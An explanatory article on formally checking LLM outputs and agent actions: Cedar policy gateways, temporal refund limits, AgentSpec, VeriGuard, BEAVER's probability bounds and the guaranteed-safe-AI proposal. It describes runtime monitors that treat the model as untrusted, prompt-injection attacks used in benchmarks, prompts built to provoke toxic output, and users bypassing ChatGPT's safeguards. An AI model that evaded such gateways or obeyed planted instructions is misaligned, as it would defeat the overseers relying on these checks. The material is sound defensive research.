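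Koomullil gives the example of a drug recommendation that gets a support score of 95%, although the drug's label contradicts a claim about the patient's kidney function. The score doesn't reflect the contradiction because it counts only support. If the contradicted claim carried 5% of the weight and the threshold were 2%, the new rule would block the recommendation.

Koomullil inserted contradictions into a test on a public set of questions. The method caught all of them but wrongly blocked 6.4% of the good answers. A method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of the good answers to catch every contradiction. These results came after several revisions of the test plan, and inserted contradictions may be easier to spot than natural ones.

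The Lean proof doesn't cover the model's judgment that a document contradicts a claim. The certificate lists that judgment as an assumption, so a reader can see what the guarantee depends on. For the parental leave answer, it could show that the software had totalled the scores correctly, but not that the employee qualifies. Amazon's service tries to derive the answer from the handbook's rule, which is harder, so its verdict establishes more if the translation is right. The service returns the translation with most verdicts, so a reader can check that assumption too.

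### Answers that no rule covers

A rude answer about parental leave is still valid if it states the rule correctly. The handbook doesn't settle whether this is a good time to take leave, because that is a matter of advice. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a repost of an AWS article, says the method "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment".

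An answer can also mix claims the policy covers with claims it doesn't. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The service may mark this as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, so an application has to read that list as well as the verdict.

Open-ended factual questions may have no rules to check answers against, so a model that translates such a question into logic has to supply its own assumptions. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) shows four attempts to formalize a question that compares how many people are related to Genghis Khan and to Julius Caesar. One attempt gave Genghis Khan at least a million relatives and Caesar at most 500,000, while another gave them 16 and 1. A solver can confirm that each set of assumptions is consistent, but this doesn't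 show that the answer is correct, because all four attempts assumed that Genghis Khan had more relatives.

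## Checking an agent's actions before they run: the Cedar policy language

An agent's action is easier to check than a chatbot's answer, because nobody has to translate it into logic. To issue a refund, a language model writes a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. The call names a tool, such as `ProcessRefund`, and supplies typed arguments, such as an amount that must be a number. The software also identifies the agent's user from the login. A program can compare the tool, arguments and user directly with a written rule.

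Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for writing authorization rules, which set out who may do what. Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, applies Cedar rules to the agents' tool calls. This feature was fully released on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate.

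### Permit, forbid and refuse by default

The check happens at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that this placement treats the model as untrusted. A misleading document can lead a model to ignore its instructions, but the gateway applies the same rules whatever the model has read. The guarantee covers only the tool calls that go through the gateway.

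The rule below adapts and shortens an AWS example. It allows refunds of up to $500:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.refundAmount <= 500 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the gateway. This rule doesn't restrict either one. The action is the tool call, and `context.input` holds its arguments.

Suppose the company also forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does:

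| Refund | Permit rule matches? | Forbid rule matches? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, order 20 days old | Yes | No | Allow |
| $300, order 120 days old | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| $700, order 20 days old | No | No | Refuse |

Cedar refuses the $700 refund, even though no rule forbids it, because it refuses by default. A company that forgets a permit rule blocks useful work, which somebody will soon notice. Forgetting a forbid rule is more dangerous, because nothing visibly fails. The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS's *Common policy patterns* suggests using a single forbid rule without conditions to shut off every tool in an emergency.

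In AWS's version of the 90-day rule, the order date is one of the arguments that the model writes. If the model copies the wrong date, Cedar applies the rule correctly but to that wrong date. A customer's membership tier can come from the login data instead. The model can't change that data, so rules that use it are more reliable.

### What is proved, and when

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language itself in Lean and proved general properties of it, such as that a matching forbid rule always takes precedence. The proofs don't directly cover the production code, which is in Rust, so the developers run the model and the production code on many random policies and requests and compare the results, much as Andrews and Zhang did with CPython. *How We Built Cedar*, a 2024 paper by the developers, reports that the proofs exposed four bugs in the component that checks policies for errors,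 and that random testing helped find 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

To check whether a particular company's rules make sense, which those proofs don't show, an analyzer translates the rules into formulas for an SMT solver. This is possible because Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests. The solver can then check a property for every possible request. For example, to check that no refund above $500 gets through, it searches for a request that the policy allows and that has `refundAmount > 500`. The rule requires at most 500, so no such request exists and the solver returns "unsat".

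AgentCore runs several standard checks of this kind. They can detect a permit rule that never applies, such as one that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", or a forbid rule that completely cancels a permit rule. A setting determines whether their findings block a policy or have no effect. The analyzer can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited editions, and somebody narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but it allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule denied. The analyzer reports that the new policy is more permissive.

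Cedar checks each tool call by ordinary computation, not by proof. It substitutes the actual values into the rules, finds that 400 is at most 500, and allows the refund.

### Two refunds of $400

Suppose an agent refunds a customer $400 twice within a few minutes. Each call satisfies the rule, so the customer receives $800. Cedar and the solver both worked correctly. This is a specification gap, because the rule limits a single refund but the company wanted to limit the total.

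No rule that looks only at the current call can close the gap without also blocking the first refund. The two calls may be identical, and Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request. The decision needs a record of what happened earlier. In an ordinary application, a developer could store each customer's total and pass it to Cedar as an extra input:

```
context.refundedSoFar + context.input.refundAmount <= 500
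```

For the first refund this gives 0 + 400, which passes. For the second it gives 400 + 400, which doesn't.

AgentCore can now keep such a record itself. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar with "temporal" rules, which can refer to an agent's earlier actions. Dogwood works out the necessary value from the history and passes it to Cedar. In simplified notation, a rule for the total would be:

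```
forbid ProcessRefund when
  the sum of refundAmount
    over all refund requests for this customer
    in the past 24 hours
  is more than 500
```

| Request | Limit per refund | Total, including this request | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refund, $400 | Passes | $400 | Passes |
| Second refund, $400 | Passes | $800 | Refused |

Such rules are easy to get wrong. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the history already includes the current request when a rule refers to the same action. A rule that also added the current amount would count it twice and block even the first refund.

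Whether the rule adds up requested or completed refunds also matters, because agents often make several calls at once. If both refunds are still in progress, a sum of completed refunds includes neither. InfoQ reports AWS's example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, while one that adds up requests blocks the third. Adding up requests is safer, but a refund that fails in the payment system may then use up part of the customer's limit.

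The history covers a single session and at most 24 hours, so a policy can't use it to total refunds from separate conversations. A limit per customer needs a record outside the session, such as the shop's refund database.

InfoQ reports that Cedar's solver analysis doesn't support temporal rules, so a set of policies that uses them can't be formally analyzed. AWS gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language. A temporal rule is probably still the better choice for the refund total, because a proof about the wrong limit is of little use. But the company then has to rely on tests to find mistakes in the new rule.

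### Rules that refusal can't enforce

A gateway that works by refusing actions can enforce a rule only if every violation requires an action the gateway could have refused. The limit on total refunds meets this condition because the gateway can refuse the second refund, which would break the limit. The limit is a safety property, like the rules that TLC checks.

"After every refund, the agent sends a confirmation" is a liveness property. Refusing actions can't enforce it, because the agent breaks the rule by failing to act. While the session is open, the agent might still send the confirmation, so we can't conclude that it has broken the rule. A one-hour deadline would make the violation detectable, but refusing actions still couldn't make the agent send the confirmation.

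Designers can often substitute a rule that works. For example, the gateway could refuse the next refund until the customer has received confirmation of the last one, though the final refund of a session might still go unconfirmed. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that treats the end of a task as another event it can check. If the agent never performs a required action, the task can end only in an error. Dogwood's developers plan to add rules about what must eventually happen.

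### What happened when researchers tested runtime rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which each rule has an event, a condition and a response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. One rule stops a simulated household robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that can safely get wet.

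The robot received safe instructions and ten categories of dangerous ones. Without the rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, but with them it carried out none. It also completed slightly fewer safe tasks with the rules, 54.3% instead of 58.6%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test shows that rules can cover known dangers but provides little evidence about unexpected ones.

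In another test, an agent was told to write risky programs. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run, or 79%. Of the 89 they didn't flag, 58 turned out not to contain the intended flaw, and excluding those raises the rate to 91%. But the researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

Agent-C enforces rules about the order of calls, such as identifying customers before opening their orders. When a call would break a rule, the system has the model generate a different one. Kamath and colleagues tested it on 115 retail customer service tasks with a simulated customer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93.0% of the tasks without Agent-C and in all of them with it. The design guarantees full compliance if the researchers translated the rules correctly, so the share of tasks completed is more informative. That share rose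 from 76.5% to 80.5%, partly because a task counted as complete only if the agent had followed the rules.

With a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C than without any rules, and 23% longer with AgentSpec. Most of AgentSpec's delay probably came from what the agent did after a refusal, because Wang and colleagues had measured only one to three milliseconds for evaluating a rule's conditions.

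Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, went further and verified the policy itself. A language model turns a safety request into a Python function that allows or refuses actions, and also writes the function's preconditions and postconditions. After automated tests, Nagini tries to prove that the function meets them. The researchers then attacked agents in several ways, such as by planting malicious instructions in the data they read. These are the average results for Claude Sonnet 4:

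| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 89.0% |
| A language model judges each action | 0% | 68.3% |
| VeriGuard | 0% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard's advantage over the judge was that it blocked less of the agents' useful work. The experiment doesn't show that the proof made agents safer, because when the researchers added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, successful attacks fell to zero after the automated tests, before Nagini ran. A proof could still matter for inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain.

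VeriGuard's trusted base also includes a second language model, which reads the agent's text at runtime and extracts the values for the policy function. If this model extracts the wrong amount, the verified function makes the wrong decision. Cedar does not need this step because the tool call already contains the amount as a separate argument.

How the system responded to a violation affected the results as much as the rules did. In a comparison using Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task stopped every attack but left no tasks completed. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan preserved 62.1% of the tasks, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the tool call and explaining why stopped every attack and preserved 63.3% of the tasks. A gateway should therefore give a reason when it refuses a call.

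### When a model writes the policy

A company's security or compliance staff usually know what an agent should be allowed to do, but they may not know Cedar. AgentCore can use a language model to draft the rules from an English description. Cedar then checks that the rules refer to real tools and arguments, and the solver looks for contradictions and for rules that allow or refuse everything. A draft with a limit of $5,000 instead of $500 would pass these checks, because they don't compare the rules with what the company meant.

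In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that missing information. Their system breaks the written requirements into small statements, and a reviewer (a person or another model) approves each one. Software then uses the approved statements to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. A model writes the policy, and the solver checks it against those limits. If the check fails, the model receives an example and a report of whether the policy is too strict or too loose.

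Some mistakes can be caught only during the review. Suppose band members should be able to download only their own band's album. If the system records that a user is a "band member" but not which band they belong to, a member of any band can download the album. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none can detect the error.

AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the known correct one in 178 of 200 test cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Another 19 policies, about one in ten of those that passed all of AutoCedar's own checks, were wrong. Of these, 17 made the more dangerous kind of error, allowing something that the correct policy denied. The researchers haven't yet tested how many of these errors human reviewers would catch.

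Models can also write rules that are too strict. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the household robot, and the rules caught about 71% of the dangerous cases. One rule banned all pouring, which would keep the robot from watering plants. AgentCore has a mode that records the result of a temporal rule without enforcing it, so a company can look for both kinds of mistake before the rule takes effect.

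### Harm through permitted actions

A $400 refund to a customer who isn't owed anything satisfies every refund rule in this section. The rules limit the damage but don't make the decision correct. With a $500 limit per session and 1,000 sessions a day, the shop could still lose up to $500,000 a day. The shop therefore also needs a limit on total refunds across all sessions, which has to use records kept outside the sessions.

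The company could also require a person to approve each refund. That can prevent some mistakes, but AWS warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them carefully. Approval is more useful if the company reserves it for large or irreversible actions and relies on the rules for the rest.

Since June 2026, Cedar policies have also been able to use results from AWS's content filters (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A policy could refuse a call if a filter's score for harmful content is above a set limit. Cedar compares the score with the limit exactly, but the score is an estimate, so such a rule can let harmful calls through and block harmless ones.

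Free text is the hardest part of a tool call to control. If an agent may email customers, a rule can require the recipient to be the logged-in customer, but it can't ensure that the advice in the email is sound. Checking the message against the company's written rules would bring back the translation problem that structured tool calls avoid.

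## Proving bounds on the model's own behaviour: BEAVER

The tools described so far check what a language model has written or is about to do, not the model itself. Researchers do prove properties of neural networks, but the standard methods work only on networks much smaller than those behind chatbots. BEAVER, a tool from the University of Illinois, avoids this limit by addressing only how likely a model is to follow a given rule when it answers a given prompt.

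### Pushing ranges through a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. To verify one, a user specifies a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a photo of a stop sign by at most one brightness level per pixel. The user also states a requirement, such as "the network still recognizes a stop sign". The verifier can't test so many images one by one, so it calculates with ranges of values.

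Suppose a tiny network takes one input, x, between −1 and 1, and computes:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, −x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The user wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Both h1 and h2 range from 0 to 1, so adding their ranges puts y between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. In fact y never exceeds 1, because h1 and h2 are never positive at the same time, but the separate ranges don't capture this.

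The verifier can recover the connection by splitting the input range at 0. When x is at most 0, h1 is 0 and y is at most 1. When x is at least 0, h2 is 0 and y is again at most 1. The requirement holds in both parts, so it holds for the whole range.

The ranges loosen with depth because each layer starts from the loose ranges of the layer before. If every layer doubled the excess width, it would grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. Splitting also takes much more computation in large networks, since 50 values that could each be positive or negative give up to 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. The best tools therefore split as little as possible and keep the ranges tight by tracking roughly how each value depends on earlier ones.

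*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the requirement or finding a counterexample. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, which are closest in design to language models, had only about 70,000 parameters. The people who proposed them deliberately made them shallow and narrow. Transformers are hard to verify partly because their attention layers multiply values that both depend on the input, which quickly loosens the ranges. Llama 3.3, one of the language models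 in the BEAVER experiments, has 70 billion parameters, almost a million times as many as those vision transformers.

One set of problems did involve language. A language model converted each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters used the list to classify the sentence, for example by whether it asked if the user was talking to a robot. The verifiers had to show that the small network gave the same answer for every list in a box that contained several paraphrases of a sentence. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a paraphrase that nobody tried may lie outside the box.

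Users of these verifiers must also trust a large amount of code, because no small kernel checks the proofs. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring machine-checkable proofs is a longer-term goal.

### A tree of possible answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because a single prompt is one input rather than a range of inputs, a program can run the network normally and read off the probabilities without analysing the network's billions of parameters.

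Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this to bound the probability that an answer satisfies a rule. They first published the method in December 2025 and have since tested it on new tasks. Suppose the first token has three possibilities:

| First token | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Complete answer that follows the rule |
| B | 0.3 | Unfinished |
| C | 0.1 | Already breaks the rule |

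The model follows the rule at least 60% of the time, because A alone has that probability. It can't do so more than 90% of the time, because C has already failed. The true probability depends on what comes after B, so BEAVER runs the model once more, on the prompt followed by B:

| After B | Probability after B | Probability of the whole sequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of answer | 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Follows the rule |
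| D | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Unfinished |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Breaks the rule |

The new bounds are:

```
lower bound = 0.60 + 0.15     = 0.75
upper bound = 1 − 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.84
```

The gap of 0.09 is the probability of the one unfinished sequence. The bounds are valid no matter when the program stops, because every possible answer either follows the rule, breaks it, or begins with an unfinished sequence. In practice, BEAVER skips very unlikely tokens to save time, but it includes their probability in the upper bound, so the bounds remain valid.

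BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished sequence, and stops when none has a probability above a chosen tolerance, such as 0.001. Suresh and colleagues prove that no method that extends one sequence at a time can reach that point in fewer runs of the model. Any such method has to extend every unfinished sequence above the tolerance. A sequence can only become less probable as it grows, so BEAVER extends exactly those sequences.

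This also limits the number of runs BEAVER needs. Two different unfinished sequences of the same length can't both occur, so the probabilities of all sequences of that length add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1,000 sequences can have a probability above 0.001. For answers of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs, although a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10^165 different answers of that length.

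### When a branch can be cut early

BEAVER can discard a whole branch if the beginning of an answer breaks the rule and no continuation could repair it. One such rule is that the answer never contains `rm`, the command that deletes files. These rules are safety properties, like the limit on an agent's total refunds.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a model to list some files, and the rule forbids `rm`, `chmod` and the password file. The model starts with `rm` with probability 0.12 and with `chmod` with probability 0.05. Cutting both branches as soon as they appear lowers the upper bound to 0.83. Without early cuts, BEAVER needs three more runs to follow the `rm` branch as far as `rm -rf /home`, and its upper bound is still 0.91 when it stops.

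The same shortcut doesn't work for the rule "The answer is a date in the form 2024-10-15", because the beginning "2024" is not a full date but can still become one. A developer can instead check whether the text so far could be completed to a valid date, and cut the branch when it can't. If answers can be any length, a rule that every answer must include a warning allows no early cut, because the warning might still come. BEAVER can handle such rules by checking only finished answers, but this takes longer.

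### Five models under pressure

The researchers tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each:

- In the privacy task, an answer broke the rule if it contained one of 3,294 email addresses from a public archive of the energy company Enron's emails.
- In the coding task, the model continued a C or C++ program, and an answer broke the rule if it matched a known insecure pattern.
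- In the toxicity task, an answer broke the rule if a classifier called Detoxify gave any beginning of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

Each prompt included instructions meant to provoke a violation, such as telling the model to swear, so the results don't describe ordinary use. The comparison method drew random answers and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. It had the same maximum budget as BEAVER. These are the average bounds on the probability of a *non-toxic* answer:

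| Model | BEAVER | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684 to 0.908 | 0.654 to 0.997 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031 to 0.317 | 0.020 to 0.954 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004 to 0.394 | 0.002 to 0.977 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566 to 0.786 | 0.552 to 0.996 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022 to 0.237 | 0.011 to 0.972 |

BEAVER labels a prompt "risky" if it proves that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time, "safe" if it proves that the model follows the rule more than 90% of the time, and "open" otherwise. On toxicity, it labelled 279 of Llama's 300 prompts risky, compared with 34 for the random method. The advantage was much smaller on code, where BEAVER found 1.2 times as many risky prompts as the random method across the five models. On privacy, the two methods gave nearly the same labels, but BEAVER needed about a thirteenth as many runs.

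BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the coding and toxicity tasks and 3.5 seconds on the privacy task, where answers were at most 16 tokens long. On the toxicity task, running Detoxify took most of the time. By processing 32 prompts at once, the researchers finished all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one H100 processor, or two for Llama.

The comparison method is a weak baseline, though. An evaluator would normally count how many random answers break the rule and calculate a confidence interval. On the coding task, BEAVER needed about 6,100 runs per prompt to narrow Qwen3-4B's bounds to an average width of 0.15. The same number of runs produces about 190 answers of 32 tokens, enough for a 95% confidence interval about 0.15 wide at most. With about 1,160 runs, BEAVER's bounds were 0.25 wide, and the interval could be as wide as 0.34. BEAVER is therefore more precise when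 runs are few, but with more runs its main advantage is that its bounds don't have the confidence interval's 5% chance of being wrong.

### Rare violations

Developers often care about violations that are much rarer than one in ten. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, explain why counting works poorly for these. If n random answers contain no harmful one, the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the probability of harm is:

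```
1 − 0.005^(1/n)
```

For 1,000 harmless answers, the upper end is about 0.5%. The lower end is zero, so the test gives no evidence that the model can produce a harmful answer.

Nazeri and colleagues deliberately search for harmful answers. They look for a direction in the model's internal values that distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, and use it to choose which branches to explore. A bad choice wastes time but can't make the result wrong, because each harmful answer counts only with the probability that the unmodified model gives it. The sum of these probabilities is a proven lower bound on the probability of harm, but the method gives no upper bound, so it can't prove that a prompt is safe.

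Suresh's team built its own version of this method and ran it on 50 prompts per task. On Gemma's toxicity prompts, that version found 20 risky ones and BEAVER found 47. The test probably favoured BEAVER, because only prompts with frequent violations counted as risky and the rival method is designed to find rare violations.

BEAVER isn't well suited to proving that violations are rare. To show that a model breaks a rule less than 1% of the time, it would have to find compliant answers with a total probability above 99%. On the toxicity task, at least a fifth of the probability was still unresolved on average for every model. This is partly because a model can phrase a polite refusal in so many ways that each version's probability falls below the tolerance.

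### What the guarantee covers

Each of BEAVER's bounds applies to one prompt, one set of weights, one way of choosing tokens and one rule. The researchers used the models' unmodified probabilities. Many applications adjust these to make answers less random, which would require new bounds. An answer counts as finished at the 32-token limit, so the bounds don't cover anything the model might write after that. The trusted base includes the software that runs the model, and the paper reports small differences in the model's probabilities from one run to the next.

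A bound for one prompt doesn't extend to a paraphrase of it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, too many to check. The researchers therefore treated their 300 toxicity prompts as a random sample from a set of 5,000. With 95% confidence, at least 89% of that set is risky for Llama and at least 14% for Qwen3-4B. These bounds don't cover prompts outside the set, which an attacker can write. The result is also far from the proofs about AI systems acting in the world that some safety proposals require.

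The rule can have a specification gap, meaning that it allows some harmful outputs or forbids some harmless ones. The rule against `rm` allows `find . -delete`, which also deletes files, but forbids a warning never to run `rm`. A toxicity classifier may accept politely worded instructions for poisoning someone and reject an answer that quotes an insult to criticize it.

Long answers are a practical obstacle, especially for models that reason at length before answering, so the researchers sampled the reasoning at random and used BEAVER only on the answer that followed. For one model, BEAVER labelled the answer distribution risky after 80 of the 164 pieces of reasoning that contained apparently secure code. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft code had stopped before the insecure line, so these cases are not evidence that the model abandoned its plan.

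BEAVER needs access to the model's probabilities, so it suits developers and users of open models. A company that controls its own chatbot can instead run a rule checker on every answer before showing it, as Amazon's service does. The developer of an open model can't rely on a checker because users can remove it, so it is more important for the developer to measure the model before release.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

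Covering many prompts at once requires some knowledge of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) turned such explanations into proofs about how often a model is right.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies very small transformers, each with a single attention layer, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the work grows quickly as inputs get longer. With 64 possible numbers and four in each input, there are 64^4, or about 17 million, inputs.

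An explanation of how the model works can make the proof much shorter. Roughly speaking, the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof that could establish this by comparing the numbers in pairs would need only 64^2, or 4,096, comparisons. But the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so it may guarantee a lower accuracy than the model has.

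Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and six unexplained influences can each change the lead by up to 1 point. In practice, they may mostly cancel out, but the proof has to allow for all six reducing the lead, which would leave it at −1. The proof therefore can't count this input as correct. Gross and colleagues identified this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle. It resembles the way ranges loosen from layer to layer in a neural network verifier.

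A proof can therefore be exact but long, or short but loose, and a better explanation improves this trade-off. If two explanations lead to proofs of the same length, the one that guarantees a higher accuracy has probably captured more of what the model does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for comparing explanations, and lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses it. The 2024 experiments gave only preliminary evidence. The researchers learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs, and could not shorten the part about copying by much.

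Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with much larger transformers but proved less about them. They passed ranges of values through GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to check whether its attention heads, which determine the words the model draws on, would keep focusing on the same word if the input changed slightly. An earlier study had described two heads in the first layer as having the same role, detecting repeated names. The researchers proved that one head kept its focus under small changes in all 60 test sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

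For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimated part of the error from samples and added a safety margin, so those results aren't fully proved. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes. Even the larger changes were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the results don't cover replacing a single word of the prompt.

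## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI and its critics

BEAVER can bound the probability that a model writes a forbidden command, but it can't show what happens after somebody runs the command. The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal would extend guarantees to the effects of a model's output on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that tests alone can't show that a system meets such standards. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

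### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and issues a certificate that people can check.

Verifying the linear search required no world model because its specification covered only inputs and outputs. A specification such as "the grid stays up" describes a consequence of the system's outputs, so proving it requires a model of how the grid responds to them.

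Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The levels in different columns aren't equivalent:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
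| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomized tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks that recognize some human concepts | Fuzzing from the outside |
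| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Rules that AI writes and people fully audit | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where problems seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known measure of what is still unchecked |
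| 9 | – | – | A proven limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A single system can combine models at different levels, such as a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of its customers. On this scale, BEAVER is a level 9 verifier without a world model.

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but the paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes estimates that would become correct with unlimited computing time. Calling such an estimate a guarantee is a stretch because, as Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) acknowledges, it can't be fully trusted when someone has to act on it.

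### Batteries on a power grid

Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, thinks it suits electrical grids because engineers already understand them well. The following example uses invented numbers and a greatly simplified grid. An AI system controls a set of large batteries and tries to earn money by charging them when power is cheap. The grid's frequency should stay near 50 hertz. It falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand.

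```
World model, for each second:
  next frequency = frequency + 0.1 × (battery + imbalance)
  battery:    −3 (charging) to +3 (supplying) gigawatts
  imbalance:  anything from −2 to +2 gigawatts

Specification:
  the frequency always stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz
```

The model assumes only that the imbalance between supply and demand on the rest of the grid stays within a range. It doesn't predict the imbalance, so the proof has to cover every value in that range.

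A gatekeeper, which is software between the AI and the batteries, checks each proposal before it takes effect:

| Frequency now | The AI's proposal | Possible frequency a second later | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9 | Charge at 1 gigawatt | 49.6 to 50.0 | Allow |
| 49.7 | Charge at 1 gigawatt | 49.4 to 49.8 | Refuse |

After a refusal, a simple backup controller takes over. It supplies 3 gigawatts when the frequency is below 49.8, charges at 3 gigawatts when it is above 50.2, and otherwise does nothing. If the frequency starts within the limits, it will be between 49.6 and 50.4 one second later. The limits therefore work like a loop invariant. A frequency that starts within them stays within them after every approved or backup action, as long as the model is right.

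As with Cedar's gateway, the guarantee doesn't depend on the neural network that makes the proposals, which could even be hostile.

A real grid has too many variables for a proof like this one. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, suggests "neural certificates" for such cases. In one common form, a small network learns to assign a number to every state of the system, and a checker confirms that the number can never cross a safety limit. In the battery example, the number could be the distance from 50 hertz. Checking a suitable function is much easier than finding one.

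The proof depends on the model in ways that are easy to miss. If a power station fails and the imbalance reaches 3 gigawatts, an approved action can take the frequency to 49.4 hertz. The model also leaves out how much energy the batteries hold. After hours of supplying power they may be empty, leaving the backup controller with nothing to supply. The specification would also allow a controller with control of the substations to keep the frequency steady by disconnecting a town.

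Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to reflect such doubts, and give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, the specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million per second, the grid is safe for a day with a probability of at least 91%, but over a year the guaranteed probability is practically zero. A 99% guarantee for a year would require an ε of about one in 3 billion. Showing this by observation alone would take roughly 300 years without a failure of the model.

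The real risk may be much lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a blackout. But the most important number in the guarantee comes from engineers' knowledge of the grid, and a proof checker can't confirm it.

### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the much stronger claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work).

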